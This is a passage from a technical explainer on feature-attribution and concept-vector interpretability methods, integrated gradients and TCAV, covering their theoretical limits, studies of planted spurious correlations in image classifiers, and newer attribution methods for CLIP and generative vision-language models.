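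Researchers draw different conclusions from the test. *GANMEX* attributes the failure to baselines of one uniform value, which would be a reason to change the baseline rather than abandon the method. Sturmfels and colleagues question the premise that a trained network and a random one should produce different maps. They trained a network on digits covered with scattered noise whose intensity encoded the answer. The network was more than 99 per cent accurate, yet its expected-gradients map looked exactly like that of a random network. They don't regard this as proof that the method is unreliable, because the informative pixels were spread over the whole picture. They acknowledge that they built the example to make this point, and they still consider the test useful on ordinary data.

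Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's weights, possibly in a way that has little to do with the prediction. But if a map stays much the same when the weights are randomised, an engineer shouldn't use its outline as evidence of what the network learned.

### The impossibility theorem

Even a noise-free attribution may not answer the engineer's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study questions about small changes to a feature, such as whether the output would rise. The following four models each have one feature, an input of 2, a baseline of 0, and a graph made of one or two straight lines.

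| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |

Models A, B and C all have an attribution of 1, but raising the feature from 2 to 2.5 raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Models A and D are identical between 1.5 and 2.5, yet their attributions differ because D has a different output at the distant baseline. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so using a different path wouldn't change it.

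The theorem applies to methods that are complete and, in a limited sense, linear. The linearity condition is that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary within an interval around its present value and that the baseline lies outside that interval. Finally, for any behaviours inside the interval that the user wants to tell apart, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in those ways there and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

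Suppose someone wants to tell models that rise near the input from models that fall, using only the attributions. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct answer for the worst-case rising model, and the sensitivity the same for the worst-case falling model. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than a coin toss, which achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The proof uses two models with the same attribution, one rising and one falling, like A and B. For very small changes, the plain gradient is enough to answer the question, although it fails the sensitivity axiom that motivated IG.

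This result concerns worst cases, and integrated gradients might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the function's slope at the input between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence about everyday use because each feature was a single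 pixel, and people normally read attribution maps by region. But they also prove a version of the theorem for groups of features, so looking at regions doesn't restore the guarantee.

Attributions are also used to rank features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently. The result matters most to someone who wants a ranking that holds after retraining, and less to an engineer explaining one fixed network.

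### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and running the network on changed inputs to answer it. To find out whether a feature can affect the output, for example, one can try *n* random values of it near the present one. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the values reach up to a distance δ, and a change of ε would matter. They prove that this test never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect with a probability of

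1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten trials find it 89 per cent of the time and twenty find it 99 per cent of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90 per cent of the time.

An engineer with a specific question needs far fewer. In the earlier example, a frame scored 0.88 and the crosswalk's pixels had a total attribution of 0.3. That 0.3 is the crosswalk's share of the rise in score from a black image to the frame. The score without the crosswalk could still be 0.85, so the engineer can't subtract 0.3 and conclude that the frame would score 0.58 and the car, which brakes above 0.7, would drive on. To find out, the engineer can paint plain road over the crosswalk and run the network again. IG is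 useful before that step because its map suggests which parts of the frame to paint over first.

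## What have the two methods revealed about convolutional networks?

The best-known results of TCAV and IG come from convolutional image classifiers that are now about a decade old. Some of these results suggested that the networks had learned unintended associations. In later experiments, researchers deliberately planted flaws in networks and tested whether the methods, and the people using them, could find the flaws.

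### Concepts in two ImageNet classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks from the mid-2010s that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. As expected, "red" scored high for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. But "female" scored high for "apron", and a concept for one race scored high for "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race.

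Of the concepts tested with TCAV, "arms" scored as the most important for the class "dumbbell". This supports earlier work by other researchers, who had generated a picture of what a network's dumbbell unit responds to. The picture showed an arm holding the weight.

These scores were relative, so they only rank the tested concepts against one another. Kim and colleagues also didn't edit the photographs, for example by replacing the woman in an apron with a man, so the scores don't establish that gender itself affected the logit.

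One check in "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", the paper that introduced TCAV, shows how a CAV can represent more than its name suggests. The check sorted pictures of stripes by how closely their activations matched a CAV for "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes, which the paper connects with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. Sorting pictures like this is an easy way for an engineer to see what a CAV represents.

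The accuracy of the linear classifiers used to derive CAVs roughly shows which layers encode each concept in a linearly detectable form. The classifiers detected colours accurately at every layer, and they detected people and objects more accurately in later layers. Concepts also differed in the layers at which they influenced the output. "Striped" already affected the zebra logit in earlier layers, whereas the effect of race on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output.

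Kim and colleagues also made two kinds of images that the network wrongly classified as zebras: essentially random noise, and ordinary photographs with changes too small to see. In both cases, the distribution of TCAV scores differed from that of real zebras, so the same label could come from quite different activations. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual scores might help detect such attacks, but they did not build or test a defence.

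### The caption experiment

Nobody knew what the networks in these examples used, so Kim and colleagues built a case in which they could estimate it. They wrote a word at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. At a noise level of 0, the word always named the object in the picture. At 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" had a 30 per cent chance of replacing the correct one, and at 1 the word was always random. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

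A network trained on captioned pictures can classify by the picture, the caption or both. To estimate which, "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", the paper that introduced TCAV, tested networks on pictures without captions. It concluded that a network used the picture if accuracy stayed high, and had relied on the caption if accuracy dropped. For TCAV, it made image CAVs from each class's pictures, and caption CAVs from images that kept the caption but had all other pixels shuffled.

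For cabs, the accuracy test indicated that every network used the image more than the caption, and the image concept had high TCAV scores. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the image concept's TCAV score. TCAV therefore agreed with the accuracy test for both classes.

They then asked 50 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the same thing from saliency maps. Each person saw maps from only one network, trained at a noise level of either 0 or 1, and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. The maps came from IG and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture. In each task, the person looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a ten-point scale, and said how confident they were.

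People correctly identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more at noise level 0 and saw no difference at noise level 1. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

Part of the problem may be how people read maps. Suppose a caption covers 1,000 pixels with an attribution of 0.0003 each, and a cab covers 10,000 pixels with 0.00006 each. The cab has twice the total attribution, 0.6 against 0.3, but the caption stands out because each of its pixels is five times as bright. With IG, readers can add up the attributions in each region instead of judging by eye. The experiment tested only the visual judgement, so it doesn't show that IG's attributions were wrong.

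But the readers can't be the whole explanation. The same people looked at both types of map, and whenever one type led them to the right answer, the other did not. In each of those cases, at least one of the two must have presented the network's behaviour misleadingly.

The estimate of the right answer may also be wrong. Suppose the cab logit is the larger of 2c and m, where c is 1 if the caption reads "cab" and m is 1 if the picture shows a cab, and every other logit is 0.5. Without a caption, the cab logit is 1, so the network classifies every cab correctly and the accuracy test suggests that it uses the picture. With the caption, the logit is 2 and the picture contributes nothing, so a map that highlights only the caption would be right. This objection is weaker at noise level 1, where the caption never names the right class, and people did no better with the cabs there.

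### Diabetic retinopathy

Networks grade diabetic retinopathy, a treatable cause of blindness, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). In an example from the paper that introduced IG, most of the attribution fell on a few spots that looked like lesions. An attribution map like this shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to work out what kind of lesions they are and whether they fit the grade.

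TCAV can test how named signs of diabetic retinopathy affect a network's predictions across all the retinal photographs with a given grade. For grade 4, Kim and colleagues found high scores for signs that doctors associate with that grade and a low score for an unrelated one. For grade 1, however, they found a relatively high score for HMA, a type of aneurysm that is a sign of a higher grade. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

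The score concerns only the grade-1 logit, so it does not by itself explain the error, although the two seem consistent. If HMA raises that logit, it makes the correct grade more likely, unless it raises the grade-2 logit by more. To explain the error, an engineer should therefore take the derivative of the *difference* between the two logits along the HMA vector.

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) studied whether IG heatmaps help doctors. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 diabetic patients without assistance, with the network's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. Their accuracy for moderate or worse disease was 79 per cent without assistance, 88 per cent with grades and 89 per cent with grades and heatmaps, according to the trade publication Ophthalmology 360. Assisted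 retina specialists were more accurate than unassisted graders or the network alone.

Almost all of this gain came from the grades. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presented the study as showing that explanations can increase doctors' accuracy and confidence, which gives the heatmaps more credit than a difference of one percentage point supports.

According to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, assistance also made doctors less accurate for patients who didn't have the disease, and one proposed remedy was a switch to turn it off. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that a heatmap of a healthy eye still highlights something if the display scales its colours to the largest attribution. Grading also took longer, by 10 to 30 seconds per image according to Nale's (2018) report on a conference talk about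 the work. Doctors became faster with practice, and their speed improved most when they had heatmaps.

The study measured how well doctors graded but did not test whether the heatmaps were faithful. As late as 2025, Biswas, Khan and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* that nobody had investigated whether such networks use the same criteria as human specialists, although the TCAV results were a start.

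### Finding planted flaws

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested a harder and more realistic task, in which the engineer doesn't know what might be wrong. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, was a co-author.

Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They then added the same artefact to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as flawed if more than 85 per cent of its predictions switched to the affected class, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every class and artefact. They therefore knew which networks relied on the artefact before they computed any explanations.

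To compare heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. IG had these values for the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on a tagged picture, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
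| Sound network on a tagged picture, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Flawed and sound network, both on an untagged picture | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row suggests that IG usually marks the tag when a network relies on it. But the second row shows that IG marks it almost as much when the network does not rely on it, especially for dogs. A bright tag on an IG map is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. This is not surprising with a black baseline, which favours bright pixels.

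The third row concerns an engineer who has no tagged pictures. The maps of the flawed and the sound network are only weakly similar, but the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much, and the engineer would normally have only one network. The maps also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no indication of the tag in this situation. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the heatmap methods, even in pictures that contained it.

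TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, but not the blur. It also produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only the other available concepts, such as clinical signs, the scores of flawed and sound networks did not differ significantly. So someone who didn't think to test hospital tags would probably have missed the problem.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the network might rely on spurious signals, and the rest did not. The median answers were:

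| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. Without the warning, users of SmoothGrad and TCAV still rated it one point lower than the sound network, so the explanations may have made them slightly more cautious. The warning also made TCAV users more suspicious of the sound network. The study didn't test IG, and SmoothGrad is only a rough substitute for it.

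*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replied that explanations contain more information about unknown flaws than people can see. The researchers replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a flawed or a sound network. For each artefact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks, used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. An accuracy of 50 per cent would mean the classifier had found no useful information.

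On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heatmaps. It was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time on pictures from the affected class that did not contain the artefact, so the flaw had changed the heatmaps even where there was no artefact to highlight. With a different method from TCAV, which reads concept labels from a network, overall accuracy was 71 to 74 per cent.

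They also criticised the measure behind the third row of the IG table. In a test with artificial heatmaps, an ideal explanation scored 0.991 and pure noise 0.996, so the measure hardly distinguished the two.

The classifier learned from maps of 70 networks with exactly the same flaw, an advantage an engineer wouldn't have. The results show that the maps contain traces of the flaw, but not how to recognise such traces without examples of them.

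### Removing a shortcut with its CAV

Once an engineer knows about a shortcut, a CAV can help remove it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In the "symmetric" versions, a shortcut agreed with the correct label in 98 per cent of the training and validation pictures.

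Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. A network trained to recognise smiles from pictures with a faint or bold watermark was 94 per cent accurate on the validation pictures, but only 51 per cent accurate, hardly better than guessing, on a test set in which the watermark was unrelated to smiling.

Two of the corrections use CAVs. P-ClArC replaces the activation *a* of every picture with

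a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here v is the CAV of the shortcut at length 1, and z is the average activation of pictures without it. After this step, all pictures have the same value along the CAV, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart. RR-ClArC instead continues training the network with a penalty for using the shortcut:

loss = ordinary loss + λ(∇h(a) · v)²

The term in brackets is TCAV's conceptual sensitivity, except that it includes weights that can switch off the correction for some classes. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

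CFKD, a third method that doesn't need a CAV, generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. An expert then judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the picture goes into the training data with its original label. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data replaced the expert.

The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the four combinations of label and shortcut. The first four rows are for symmetric datasets, and the follicle data contain a natural shortcut. For these results, the CAV methods used information about which pictures contained the shortcut.

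| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

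The large gains for brightness and tissue colour suggest that the CAVs captured something the networks used. The evidence is indirect, because P-ClArC also involved further training in these experiments, which may have caused some of the gain. The CAV methods achieved little for gender, which shows in many features of a face. CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but Bender had also led CFKD's development, and the method's stand-in expert had learned from data the other methods did not have.

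Finding the shortcut was harder than correcting it. Delzer and Bender tried to identify the affected pictures with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. SpRAy can work with any attribution method, but they used one related to layer-wise relevance propagation, so the results don't test IG directly. On four of the nine datasets, they couldn't obtain usable labels for the shortcut. On the symmetric smiling data, only 20 per cent of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one of the two rare groups belonged there.

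Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed real shortcuts that nobody had planted. It picked out pictures with a black bar across them, which by chance occurred only in the healthy class, instead of the tissue's colour tint. For blond hair, it grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender. But Delzer and Bender already knew what they were looking for, tried many settings and usually had to mark the groups by hand. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced even the successful results.

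### Combining concepts with heatmaps

ConEx (Elisha and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and a segmentation model to find concepts, and it also marks them on the image. For a picture of a hornbill, its map might show that the network used the yellow beak, whereas an ordinary heatmap would only highlight that area.

To locate a concept in a convolutional network, ConEx averages the CAV over all positions, which leaves one weight for each channel. It multiplies each channel's activations by that channel's weight and adds the results to get a map of where the concept appears. It then multiplies this map by a class-relevance map from layer-wise relevance propagation, so a region stands out only if it shows the concept and matters to the class.

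Finally, ConEx blanks out the region of each concept and measures the relative drop in the probability of the class:

weight = (p − p without the concept) / p

For example, if removing the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak gets a weight of 0.25. The final map is the weighted sum of the maps for all the concepts of the class. ConEx produces these maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, it can measure a concept's importance only for a whole class.

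Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with eight heatmap methods in insertion and deletion tests. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion, where higher is better, and 8.5 for deletion, where lower is better. IG scored 49.1 and 11.5, and the closest competitor, Integrated Iterated Attributions, scored 58.0 and 9.5. ConEx also came first for the other networks and datasets in their main comparison. However, ConEx computes its weights by removing regions and measuring the drop in probability, which is very close to what a deletion test measures. This probably gives it an advantage over methods that don't remove regions.

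A test with drawings of birds partly addresses this concern, because parts of the drawings can be removed cleanly. ConEx did best on all three measures: whether an explanation includes every important part, whether it includes only important parts, and whether it distinguishes between classes. The test did not include IG.

In a separate study, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx and 58 per cent with the older method ACE, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. ConEx's concepts were therefore easier to recognise, but the study didn't test whether people could use them to find a flaw.

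For that purpose, ConEx's preference for concepts that cover the object itself may be a disadvantage. If a network recognises basketballs by the players' jerseys, a faithful map has to highlight the jerseys, but Elisha and colleagues count it as a strength that ConEx's maps exclude such spurious correlations.

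## What do the methods reveal about vision-language models?

An engineer applying TCAV or IG to a vision-language model first has to choose which number to explain, whereas a convolutional classifier provides one logit for each class. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that the outputs to explain now include token probabilities, whole strings of text and bounding boxes.

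For a contrastive model such as CLIP, the number is the similarity between an image *a* and a caption *b*:

s = g(a) · h(b)

Here g is the image network and h is the text network. For a generative model, the number is usually the log-probability of one token of the answer, given the image, the question and the tokens before it:

log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Because IG is linear, its attributions for the answer are the sum of its attributions for the individual tokens, as long as the wording of the answer stays fixed.

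Many tokens in an answer depend little on the image. For example, a model can predict "of" after "in front" from the text alone. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) therefore reports separate results for the tokens whose logits change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked.

### Crediting pairs of regions and words

An engineer who uses CLIP with fixed captions can apply ordinary IG. An image's similarity to "a photo of a pedestrian" minus its similarity to "a photo of an empty road" is a single number that depends only on the pixels, so IG can divide it among them. But the result doesn't show which region matched which word.

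Suppose a frame shows a woman and a bicycle, and the caption mentions both. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the woman and the bicycle are in the image, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the caption names them. If the image vector is (x₁, x₂) and the caption vector is (y₁ − 0.5y₂, y₂ − 0.5y₁), the similarity is 1 and consists of four products:

| | "woman" | "bicycle" | Total for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
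| Bicycle | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total for the word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a baseline of zero, IG gives the right-hand column if the caption is fixed and the bottom row if the image is fixed. A model that matched every region equally with every word, with 0.25 in each of the four cells, would give the same column and row.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended IG to fill in the cells. They use two baselines, a black image r and a caption of padding tokens q, and start from this expression:

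f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, q) + f(r, q)

Here f is the similarity. The subtractions remove what the caption scores with a black image and what the image scores with an empty caption, which leaves the joint effect of the two. This effect equals a double integral of the second derivative of f, taken once with respect to an image feature and once with respect to a caption feature. Since neither network receives the other's input, the double integral splits into two ordinary ones:

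A_ij = (a_i − r_i) × Σ_k J_ki K_kj × (b_j − q_j)

J_ki is the average gradient of the *k*-th entry of the image vector with respect to image feature *i*, along the straight line from the black image to the real one. K_kj is the corresponding average for the caption vector and caption feature *j*. With 50 points on each line, the software computes gradients at 100 points instead of all 2,500 pairs of points.

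The pair attributions add up to the four-term expression, which equals the similarity only if the other three terms cancel or are close to zero. Suppose the similarity is 0.30, but the caption scores 0.10 with a black image, the image scores 0.12 with an empty caption, and the two baselines score 0.08 with each other. The attributions then add up to 0.16. An engineer can calculate the other three terms in a few runs and should report them with the map.

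The method already has a use outside engineering. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses it with CLIP to predict which parts of a scene people look at.

### What the pair attributions show about CLIP

Moeller and colleagues ran a deletion test that removed image patches and tracked the image's similarity to the caption. On OpenAI's original CLIP, their method scored 16.3, compared with 20.3 for the best of the four rival methods for pairs and 20.5 for a random order (lower is better). When they removed words instead of patches, one rival, InteractionLIME, did about as well as their method.

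They also checked whether the patch with the highest attribution for a word such as "clock" lay inside the box people had drawn around the object. It did in 79 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for the best rival. For a version of CLIP trained on other web data, the figure was 63 per cent. Further training on captioned pictures from the same collection, without the boxes, raised it to 83 per cent. The pictures stayed the same and only the weights changed, so the maps reflect more than the outlines of objects.

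CLIP also seems to penalise mismatches. In pictures with two different objects, the attribution between a word and the object it names was positive 97 per cent of the time, while the attribution between the word and the other object was negative 66 per cent of the time. Ordinary IG would show only the sum of these effects.

Deletion tests produce unnatural pictures, so Moeller and colleagues instead replaced one object in a caption with a plausible alternative that wasn't in the picture. In a hand-made set of 100 pairs, both the similarity between picture and caption and the attribution to the object's region fell about 95 per cent of the time. In a larger set made with templates, the similarity fell 89 per cent of the time and the attribution 74 per cent.

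Moeller and colleagues sorted about 200 of the worst failures for each of three models, and about half came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, whose objects usually appear together. They suspect that CLIP has trouble telling such objects apart because captions of whole scenes do little to teach it the difference. If the attribution for "pedestrian" falls on the crosswalk in a street scene, this may be why. But comparing the attribution with a box around the pedestrian can't show whether the model or the attribution method made the mistake, so the engineer would still have to edit out the crosswalk to find out.

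### Integrated gradients on generative models

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applied IG to a generative model to compare the influence of the image with that of the text. It attributed the logit of the predicted next token to the embeddings at the language model's first layer, so both words and image patches received attributions. The baseline used a black image and replaced the user's words with padding tokens, but kept the prompt's fixed markers.

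The calculation used only 8 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 for much simpler networks, so a completeness check would be especially important here. The comparison also used absolute values, which can exaggerate the influence of an input whose contributions cancel. If two image patches have attributions of 0.5 and −0.4 and one word has 0.3, the image gets 75 per cent of the absolute total, although its net contribution is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the word.

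There is little direct evidence of how faithful IG is on generative models, because recent comparisons tend to leave it out. The closest test is in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, which compares its own method, EAGLE, with IGOS++, a method that uses integrated gradients to search for important regions. EAGLE had better faithfulness scores for every model, both for captions and for answers to questions, but its lead was smaller for questions. The paper attributes this to answers depending more on reasoning and language habits than on the image. On a model with 7 billion parameters, EAGLE needed 17.7 gigabytes of memory and IGOS++ needed 96.9. Because IGOS++ adds a search to IG, the comparison is only weak evidence about the accuracy of plain IG.

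### How earlier words absorb credit

A generative vision-language model predicts each word from the image and the words it has already generated. Suppose it writes "There is a pedestrian ahead, so the car should brake." Once "pedestrian" is in the text, the model may be able to predict "brake" from that word alone. Integrated Gradients might then attribute "brake" mostly to the word "pedestrian", even though the model generated that word because of the image.

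In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. A method that counted only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the intermediate words raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

Their method, VTRACE, first estimates from the model's attention how much each token contributes directly to each later one. With these estimates in a matrix W, the total over all paths is

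R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

The first term contains the direct contributions, the second contains those that pass through one other token, and so on. The number γ sets the weight of longer paths. For example, with γ = 1, a patch might contribute 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to each of three words, each of which contributes 0.4 to the answer. The total is 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, of which 0.6 is indirect.

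VTRACE then corrects the balance between image and text, because existing methods tend to rank answer letters and punctuation above relevant image patches. It masks the image, the text, and both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. It uses the Shapley-Shubik method to divide the total between image and text, treating them as the only two features. Suppose the log-probability falls by 3, 5 and 6 respectively. Masking the image lowers it by 3 if the image is masked first, and by 6 − 5 = 1 if the text is masked first. The average is 2 for the image, and the same calculation gives 4 for the text. VTRACE therefore scales the scores so that the image gets a third of the total.

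On one set of visual questions, with the model Qwen3-VL-8B and only image patches removed, VTRACE scored 0.600 for insertion and 0.352 for deletion, while the best of seven competing methods scored 0.563 and 0.384. This lead must come from parts of VTRACE other than its scaling step. That step resembles a deletion test, which could give VTRACE an unfair advantage, but it multiplies all image scores by the same factor and so can't change the ranking of the patches.

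Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their method with IG. IG's gradients would capture part of the indirect effect, namely the image's influence on the activations at earlier words. But they can't capture the image's influence on *which* words the model chose, because IG holds those words fixed.

### How earlier words distort later maps

Earlier words can also add false highlights to the maps of later words. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a map for "fork" that also highlights the plate, which the model had just mentioned.

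Their method, TAM, starts with a simple map. A generative model computes the logit of "fork" by multiplying its current activation by a list of weights for that token. TAM applies the same weights to the activation at each image patch, so a patch stands out if its activation resembles those from which the model would produce "fork". To estimate the interference, TAM averages the maps of all earlier tokens, giving more weight to those most closely related to "fork". It then subtracts this average from the map:

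corrected map = A − sE

A is the original map, E is the weighted average, and *s* is the number that brings sE closest to A by least squares. Suppose patches of a plate, a fork and a tablecloth have the values (6, 4, 1) in A and (3, 1, 0) in E. Then s = (6 × 3 + 4 × 1) / (3² + 1²) = 2.2, and A − sE is (−0.6, 1.8, 1), so the fork now stands out instead of the plate. TAM then sets the negative value to zero and smooths isolated bright spots with a filter.

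Li and colleagues tested TAM on picture captions. For object words, they measured the overlap between the map and a hand-drawn outline of the object. For words such as "the" and "is", which the model can't read off the image, they measured how much of the map stayed dark. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. For Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, the percentages were:

| Version | Object words | Function words | Combined |
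|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| With subtraction | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| With filter | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| With both (TAM) | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |

On its own, the subtraction mostly cleared the maps for function words and hardly improved those for objects. The whole method raised the combined score by 5 to 11 percentage points across seven models. The later *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) averages maps from several versions of the picture, each divided into patches differently, then applies a similar subtraction. This raised the combined score for the same model from 39.1 to 44.5.

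These scores measure plausibility. Li and colleagues argue that deletion tests of faithfulness don't work for generative models, because masking part of the image changes the text the model writes. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original text and measuring how masking changes its probability.

TAM has a more basic limitation as evidence of what a model uses, because its map shows what each patch's activation encodes. If the activations come from the last layer, they can't have affected the answer, since the model computes the next token from the activation at the current text position. TAM's subtraction could also remove real evidence. If the model mentions a crosswalk and then a pedestrian, and it recognised the pedestrian partly because of the crosswalk, TAM would treat the crosswalk's highlight on the map for "pedestrian" as interference and reduce it. This would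 hide the spurious correlation an engineer is looking for. Li and colleagues call their correction "estimated causal inference", but it doesn't intervene on the image or the model.

### Concept vectors from pictures, words and patches

An engineer can apply TCAV to a vision-language model by learning a CAV from pictures with and without a concept, as with a convolutional network. The conceptual sensitivity is then the derivative along the CAV of either the image-text similarity or a token's log-probability.

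CLIP places captions and images in the same space, so subtracting the vector for "a road" from the vector for "a road with a crosswalk" gives a candidate concept vector without using any images. Generative models are not designed to have this shared space, and earlier studies found that their activations for images and text become similar only in the middle or late layers.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found similarities much earlier in Gemma 3 4B, a generative model with 34 layers. They ran a word such as "Jupiter" through the model, recorded its activation at a chosen layer, and subtracted the average activation of 100 other words to get a vector for the word. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until its activations at that layer pointed in the same direction as the vector. Finally, they asked GPT-5 what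 the image showed.

When asked questions that named the category, such as "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70 per cent of the seasons at the first layer. Without this hint, it reliably recognised only animals. The result for seasons is less impressive with the hint because there are only four to guess from. However, the search for a suitable image can fail even when the vectors match, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

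An engineer might therefore be able to type "crosswalk" instead of collecting pictures. But the engineer would have to check whether the resulting vector affects the model's answers and whether it separates photographs with and without a crosswalk, because Wybitul and colleagues didn't test their vectors for either.

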